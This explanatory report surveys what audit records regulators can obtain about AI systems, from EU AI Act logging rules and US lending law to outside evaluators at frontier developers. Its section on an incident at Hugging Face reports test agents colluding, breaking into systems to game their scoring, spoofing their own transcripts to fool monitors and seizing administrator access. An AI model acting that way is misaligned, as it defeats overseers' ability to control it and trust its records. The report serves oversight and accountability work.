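Figuera suggests a weaker safeguard that requires the agent to collect receipts regularly from designated services. Missing receipts would be a warning, but a full set would show only that the agent had contacted those services. It could have deleted any number of files in between.

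A firm that can't close off the other routes can make a smaller claim. A complete gateway log may support "every email that passed through this gateway in March had a permission", but it can't support "the agent never disclosed a confidential document".

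## What records can regulators demand when AI is used in high-stakes decisions?

An auditor can test a log only if somebody has kept it and has to hand it over. The European Union has written detailed record-keeping rules for AI that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a diagnosis, though most of these rules don't apply yet. American regulators rely mainly on lending and medical rules that predate AI agents.

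### Which systems, and from when

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its main record-keeping duties only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the Act's list of such uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device.

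The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a Dutch bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

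A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the provider had sold at least one unit of the same type and model by then. The software company could launch its scoring system in November 2027 and still sell it unchanged, without logs, in 2029. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

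A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls under a listed use, for instance because it only reformats job applications. A credit scoring system can't qualify for this exemption because it profiles people. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The amending regulation kept the database entry but removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from it. An authority can still request the full assessment, but the database now contains less information that might prompt it to do so.

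### Documentation that the provider writes

| Record | Who writes it | How long someone must keep it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | The provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | An independent assessor for some systems, but none before sale for most listed uses |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | The system's software | At least six months | None required |
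| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | The provider | Article 73 sets no period | The deployer must separately notify the authority, which can investigate |

Technical documentation covers how the provider built and tested the system, what data it used and what the tests found. The provider must write it before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form.

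For most listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. Nobody outside the company needs to read the credit-scoring documentation unless an authority asks for it. An outside assessor, called a *notified body*, examines many medical devices and some biometric systems. The provider pays the notified body, but a government has to approve the assessor first.

Good documentation may also describe a different version of the system from the one the bank ran. Zhao treats "the deployed agent is the one we documented" as a claim that needs its own evidence. Each run's records would have to identify the model, its tool definitions, and controls such as an approval step, so that an auditor could match them to the documented versions. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers documentation of data sets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it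 doesn't meet this need.

### Logs that the software writes

High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and monitor its operation. The list doesn't include explaining individual decisions. Zhao makes the related criticism that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

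The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Article 12(3), reproduced by DATUREX (2024), a German data-protection consultancy, requires the log to contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The log need not contain inputs that produced no match, so an investigator could use it to examine a false match but would learn little about how often the system failed to recognise someone.

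The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. For a bank's loan-scoring system, the software company probably controls the logs if it hosts the system, and the bank probably does if it runs the system on its own servers. If a customer is refused a loan in January and complains in September, the log could already be gone, although the bank would have trouble arguing that six months suited a 30-year mortgage. Financial institutions must also keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires, which they may have to keep for longer.

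Neither Article 12 nor the retention rules require the log to be tamper-evident or a copy to be kept outside the firm. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they work, but this does not protect against a provider or deployer editing its own log.

Two standards are meant to supply the detail the Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging events in AI systems, designed for use alongside a firm's risk management. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Zhao, standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging in September 2026. He found that the drafts he could read described what to record but did not link the records to particular claims.

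Such standards are voluntary. A provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only after the EU has cited the final standard in its Official Journal. Article 12 requires neither tamper evidence nor an independent record, so a provider could comply with it without either, even if a standard recommended both.

A separate IETF working group draft on how agents get permission to act requires tamper-evident audit records, though it creates no legal duty. Zhao notes that its seven minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the draft's requirements without showing where a confidential file went.

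### Reports after something goes wrong

A provider must report a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can file an incomplete report first and add to it later.

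The provider then investigates its own system, much as the railway in *Palmer v. Hoffman* investigated its own accident. Article 73 limits the damage this can do. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system, for example by retraining the model, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The deployer must also tell the provider and the authority about any serious incident it identifies. An authority may therefore receive one account from the software company and another from the bank, and each firm has a reason to blame the other. Having both accounts is useful after a physical injury but may not help with a discriminatory refusal, because neither firm may have noticed a pattern across thousands of applications.

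The amending regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73. The article's reporting duty therefore seems to apply to few systems before December 2027.

### What an authority can open

Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give a national authority, on a reasoned request, the documents that show compliance and any logs they control. This duty covers only providers. If a deployer, such as a bank, holds the logs, the authority has to rely on the deployer's general duty to cooperate and on its own powers under product-safety law.

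Article 74(12) of the EU AI Act gives authorities "full access" to a system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other tests and checks or found them insufficient. Putting data before code makes sense for a machine-learning system, because authorities may learn little from the code about why the system refused someone, while the training data might show that it learned from biased decisions.

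Under the amending regulation, an equality body investigating discrimination asks the market surveillance authority for records kept under the Act, and that authority gets them from the company if necessary. The equality body keeps any separate power it has to ask the company directly.

The European Union's amending regulation gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the AI Act. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would supervise a hiring assistant that an AI developer builds on its own model, but not AI in medical devices or most systems that banks provide.

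The AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary. An early order would stop a log from being deleted after six months. Its officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records, seal them during an inspection and ask staff for explanations. A company may decline a simple request for information, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office requests the information by formal decision, the company must answer completely, and it can face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to do so.

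### What an American lender must be able to show

Regulation B, the US rule against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the specific principal reasons, or that they can ask for them. This applies whether a person, a formula or an AI agent made the decision. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

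For scoring systems, the official commentary suggests that the lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average 90 points for repayment history and 60 for existing debt, and a refused applicant got 85 and 30. Debt is the principal reason for the refusal, because the applicant fell 30 points short on it and only 5 short on repayment history. The lender doesn't have to explain why the system counts debt so heavily.

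A scorecard makes this calculation easy, but a more complex model may combine hundreds of facts in ways that don't separate neatly into points. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders using such models not to pick the closest reason on its sample form unless it was the actual reason. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) point out in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that the requirement remains in Regulation B and that the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. The withdrawal removed only the agency's explanation of how the requirement applies to AI.

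The lender writes the notice about its own decision, and no outsider has to confirm that the notice is accurate. An examiner can compare the notice with the information the lender must keep for 25 months, but the comparison is useful only if that information includes what the model used.

Bank supervisors also issue guidance on how banks should manage models. For 15 years the main document was SR 11-7, which relied on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by competent, objective people. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April 2026 with SR 26-2. Guda and colleagues report that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to a bank's general risk management. A bank that replaced its statistical scorecard with a team of AI agents would therefore have less specific guidance, even though the agents are harder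 to check.

Lenders often estimate a home's value with an *automated valuation model*, software that works mainly from past sales and property data. Since October 2025, a rule from six federal agencies has required mortgage lenders that use these estimates in credit decisions to adopt controls. The controls must give a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, require random sample testing and reviews, and comply with anti-discrimination law.

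The lender designs these controls and may run the tests itself, and the rule sets no sample size. But an examiner has an unusually good outside check on the model's estimates, because sale prices are in public or commercial records that the lender can't edit. These records might show, for example, that a house the model valued at $310,000 sold a month later for $270,000. One bad estimate proves little, but the lender would find it hard to explain a sample in which the estimates ran high on almost every loan it wanted to make.

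Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have added requirements for lenders that use AI, and Freddie Mac's took effect in March 2026. The requirements mainly cover governance, such as written policies and oversight of the systems in use. They bind lenders by contract, and a lender that ignored them would risk its ability to sell loans, which can matter more than a small fine.

### Medical software and medicine factories

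The FDA regulates AI that diagnoses or treats patients mostly through its general rules for medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. The FDA can therefore learn of a death from someone who didn't build the software, but only if the hospital suspects that the software played a part, and a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a scan may never suspect that.

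The FDA's revised quality regulation, which took effect in February 2026, ended an exemption that had kept a manufacturer's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews out of routine inspections. These are the company's own records, but staff often write them to find faults rather than to defend the product. A company might respond by writing less candid audits.

A 2016 statute excludes some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. If a program recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind its advice, the doctor's review takes the place of FDA's oversight, and the developer doesn't have to follow the device rules on records. In January 2026,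 FDA revised its nonbinding guidance on which software qualifies for the exclusion.

The exclusion depends on the doctor being able to check. A language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a busy doctor would struggle to tell it from an accurate one.

European regulators have proposed more specific rules for AI in medicine factories, where software might decide whether a batch of tablets passes inspection. They published draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing guide for consultation in July 2025. The annex would apply to models that don't change in use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and models that keep learning should not be used in critical tasks.

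The draft would also have manufacturers keep test data away from the people who train the model, so that they can't tune the model to the test. This separates two groups inside one company, as Zhao's example separates the agent from the mail gateway, so it does more to prevent self-deception than fraud by management. For critical tasks, the draft says the system should log which features of the data contributed to a decision, such as the mark on a tablet that led to its rejection. Article 12 of the AI Act has no equivalent requirement. Manufacturers have no duty to follow the annex while it remains a draft.

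### When several agents make one decision

An output log records what a system decided, but if several AI agents contributed to the decision, an error may lie in what one passed to another. Suppose a lender uses four agents to process the application from Ana Ruiz, the hospital technician with the catering business.

| Agent | What it did | Record needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent | Missed the catering profit on her tax transcript and reported $5,500 of monthly income instead of $6,300 | The transcript, and the figure the agent passed on |
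| Debt agent | Correctly reported $2,300 of monthly obligations | The credit report and her application |
| Policy agent | Retrieved an old policy that refused anyone whose obligations exceeded 40 percent of income, when the current limit was 45 percent | The version it retrieved, and the lender's list of approved versions |
| Decision agent | Calculated 42 percent and refused the loan | The two figures and the policy it received |

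The output log contains one line, "Refused: obligations too high for income", which accurately describes what the decision agent considered. But the log doesn't show that the agent used the wrong income and an old policy, and Ruiz was refused only because of both mistakes. Her ratio with the right income was 37 percent, which passes even under the old policy, and she would have passed under the right policy even with the wrong income. Each agent might also have a good log of its own that nobody can match to Ruiz.

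Guda and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, encountered both problems in a system they had deployed to check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. A coordinating agent directed other agents that examined identity documents, fetched credit-bureau data and applied the lender's policies. The earlier, partly manual process handled about 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

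The logs included the agents' tool calls but not the case numbers, so internal auditors couldn't reliably trace an applicant's refusal to the documents and policy checks behind it. The team fixed this by making every tool require a case number, which meant changing tools built without one. The auditors also found that agents were using an outdated policy and demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Afterwards, a person had to approve each new policy version before the agents could use it, and the system logged which version it had applied.

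These results come from the people who built the system, and internal reviewers judged the new trail adequate. The failures are still believable because they are ordinary. A hash chain would not have revealed either one, since nobody had tampered with anything.

The paper also contains a proof about a program that checks a case's records. The program passes a case exactly when five conditions hold:

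- every recorded step carries the case number;
- the agents used only tools they were allowed to use;
- the policy was approved and current;
- the model received no unredacted personal details;
- the basis for the decision can be reconstructed.

The proof assumes that every call to a tool or to the model goes through the logging system, and that every entry is filed under the correct case number. A regulator would need separate evidence for both assumptions.

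The proof also assumes that the decision agent's list of factors is accurate. If that agent is a language model, it may list "debt" because debt is a common reason for refusal, even when another factor determined the decision. The lender could then reconstruct every message between the agents and still send Ruiz an inaccurate notice.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes two trails that an investigator needs. One follows authority from the person who gave the instruction, through each agent, to the tool that acted. The other follows information from its source to the decision. In Ruiz's case, the first trail would show that the lender had authorised the decision agent to refuse loans, but only the second would lead back to the tax transcript. The review found that few documented deployments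 reliably make every important action traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

Different companies can also make linked decisions. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned a German agency that sold credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people affected by many of the uses listed in the Act to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The deployer must provide the explanation, but it may need records that other companies hold.

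Vendors are designing formats for this evidence. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed statement that links an outcome, such as a change to a program, to the hashes of all the agent sessions that produced it. They work for JFrog, which sells software for storing such records, and they report no results from using the design. Their version for customer support allows the firm to omit the session log if it contains a product secret. In their invented example, an agent refuses a customer a refund. If the firm omitted that log, the customer's adviser could verify the signature, but the signed statement would contain little more than the firm's own summary.

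Kainan and Hershman note that the AI Act defines no format for an agent session, and that adopting their format doesn't certify compliance. Guda and colleagues read more into the rules. They call limits on agents' behaviour "FINRA-mandated", citing a 2026 annual report from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, but the report offers findings and suggestions and creates no new requirements. They also argue that a deployer breaches Article 26 of the AI Act if its agent has access to tools beyond those envisaged in its instructions for use. Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to ensure they follow those instructions, but it doesn't mention surplus permissions. A regulator might accept the argument but couldn't simply cite the text.

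A lender can go beyond reconstruction and test a stated reason. It could rerun Ruiz's stored case through the same agents with $6,300 of income, then with the current policy, and see whether the answer changes. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, it would need to repeat each run many times. It would also need the exact model versions, tool outputs and policies from the day of the decision. If the lender rents its model from a developer that has since retired that version, the lender can't run the test.

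## What evidence can regulators obtain from frontier AI developers?

*Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To judge whether one of these models is safe, regulators depend mostly on evidence from the company that built it. Even after retiring a model, a developer may still have a copy of it and the records of its training and testing.

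### Why the evidence starts with the developer

An outsider can give a released model tasks and see what it does, but can't watch the training, try earlier versions or see how the developer's staff use the model. An employer has to record a borrower's wages to pay them, but nobody outside a developer has a similar reason to record a training run. A cloud company may know how much computing power the developer rented, but probably not what the developer did with it.

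METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of AI automating its research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on its own test suites, monitoring and staff survey, none of which it had published.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Until recently, outside evaluators could often test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models itself, adds that many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring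 covers every agent it runs, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

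The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer also counts the operations, so its own records are the starting point for deciding which rules apply.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also use these powers to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer has to provide access to the model, which can include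 the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under DORA, a cloud company that refuses access to financial inspectors risks a penalty of only about half a percent of its annual turnover.

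Article 92 is the most useful of these powers for a regulator who distrusts the developer, because the regulator chooses the tester and the tester records the results. But a test only shows how the model behaves at the time of testing. To learn what happened during an earlier training run, the AI Office would still need the developer's logs.

The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The Commission could ask how OpenAI manages the risks of the models it sells, but OpenAI could argue that the research model's records are outside the Act. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office the power to enter premises, but that power concerns AI systems such as chatbots, so it may not settle that argument.

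### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories can use the Code to show compliance, but other developers must find another way to show it. Most large developers signed, although Meta declined and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to keep documentation of the model's design, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. The AI Office's copy, like a checkpoint of a log, prevents the developer from revising the report unnoticed after an accident.

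The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test these models, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. The developer chooses the evaluators and has to justify its choice to the AI Office, so the evaluators would probably score 2 out of 3 for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

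### California, New York and the states preparing for audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
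| Who has the strictest duties? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
| How soon must they report an incident? | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| How long must they keep records? | Ten years for model documentation and five for incidents | Five years for the unredacted versions of published documents | At least five years for unredacted versions |
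| Must outsiders evaluate the model? | Usually, and the developer chooses them | No, but the developer must disclose how far it used them | No |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator who obtains them can check whether the explanation was honest.

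SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries cover models that nobody outside the company can test, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. The law gives the state no right to run its own tests. It protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the state's best chance of learning what a summary left out.

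The reporting duty also has a high threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around safeguards can count only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, met either test.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes other state laws that go further towards outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on how results are kept and published. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a state register and bans unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia's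 HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but it doesn't change who chooses and pays the auditor. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on these bills, expects auditors to protect their reputations, citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's books. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving them. An auditor of frontier developers may be under more pressure to satisfy its client, because there are only a few possible clients. Where developers would otherwise hire their own auditors, as banks hired the reviewers of their own foreclosures, a state could reduce this pressure by assigning the auditors itself.

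### The federal testing framework

No general federal law requires frontier developers to hand over this kind of evidence. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government runs a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that declines voluntary testing might reasonably worry about similar treatment.

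The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell which records the government asks for, what its testers found, or how long anyone keeps the results. The government may have good evidence, but state regulators and courts can't rely on evidence they haven't seen.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best public evidence of what outside access can achieve.

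### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack was apparently meant to reveal how OpenAI scored the exercises so that the agents could cheat.

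OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to conduct the investigation described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators focused on the last week. They agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. American air-crash investigators, by contrast, decide for themselves what to examine and can subpoena the records.

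| Evidence | How the investigators got it | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged | OpenAI copied them from its server on 20 July | Whether agents had altered any before then |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning | OpenAI selected them by keyword search | What the missing parts contained, and whether agents had subtly falsified others |
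| Explanations from nine OpenAI researchers | The investigators asked to speak to them | Whatever the records couldn't confirm |
| The research model behind about 95 percent of the agents | They didn't get it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | How it would have behaved in other circumstances |

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This made the transcripts a poor sample for judging what the other agents had been doing. After the investigators raised the problem in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had searched for any agent that had used the main message board during the incident.

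To test whether the new set was complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the set captured slightly more than 90 percent of that activity.

Dai and colleagues used the same method when they compared a harness's log with a separate ledger. It is good at detecting accidental gaps. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the comparison couldn't rule out that an agent had been removed from both. The investigators noticed no sign of this and described OpenAI as very forthcoming. They could check the transcripts against one independent fact. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts were consistent with that.

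The agents were also trying to falsify the records. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

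The copy of the message board had a similar weakness, because agents had obtained administrator access to the system hosting the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any way that mattered, partly because the agents had little reason to. If an outside custodian had received the messages as the agents sent them, that would have removed most of the doubt. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as critical to security.

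Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is roughly a short word), far too long for the three investigators to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents involved. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

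OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The investigators stood by their findings, but disclosed that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator with a legal right to the records wouldn't have had this concern, because it wouldn't need an invitation.

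According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, covering events before and after the attack. METR hadn't seen the report beforehand and didn't check its claims, so METR's investigation doesn't corroborate OpenAI's account of what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

### METR's access at Anthropic

According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies in July to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised "employee-like access" for a permanent team of outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

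Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment, desks and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic describes these redactions as narrow.

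METR's 5 November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much redactions can remove. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR.

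Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had occurred. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

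Bot Mutiny reports that progress on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Readers can weigh these two figures themselves, but they have to trust METR about the redacted evidence. METR found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

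METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the same report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea how close the estimate was to two.

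The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had trouble reaching that view.

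Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

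The comparison with bank supervisors seems wrong, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. METR is less dependent on developers financially. It takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months of 2026, according to METR's list of updates. It has also published findings unfavourable to developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations. However, METR can publish such findings only as long as the companies keep giving it access.

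### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These evaluators can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, but only those each assessment needs.

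The evaluators' assignments vary in scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developer's control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

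OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo has the right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

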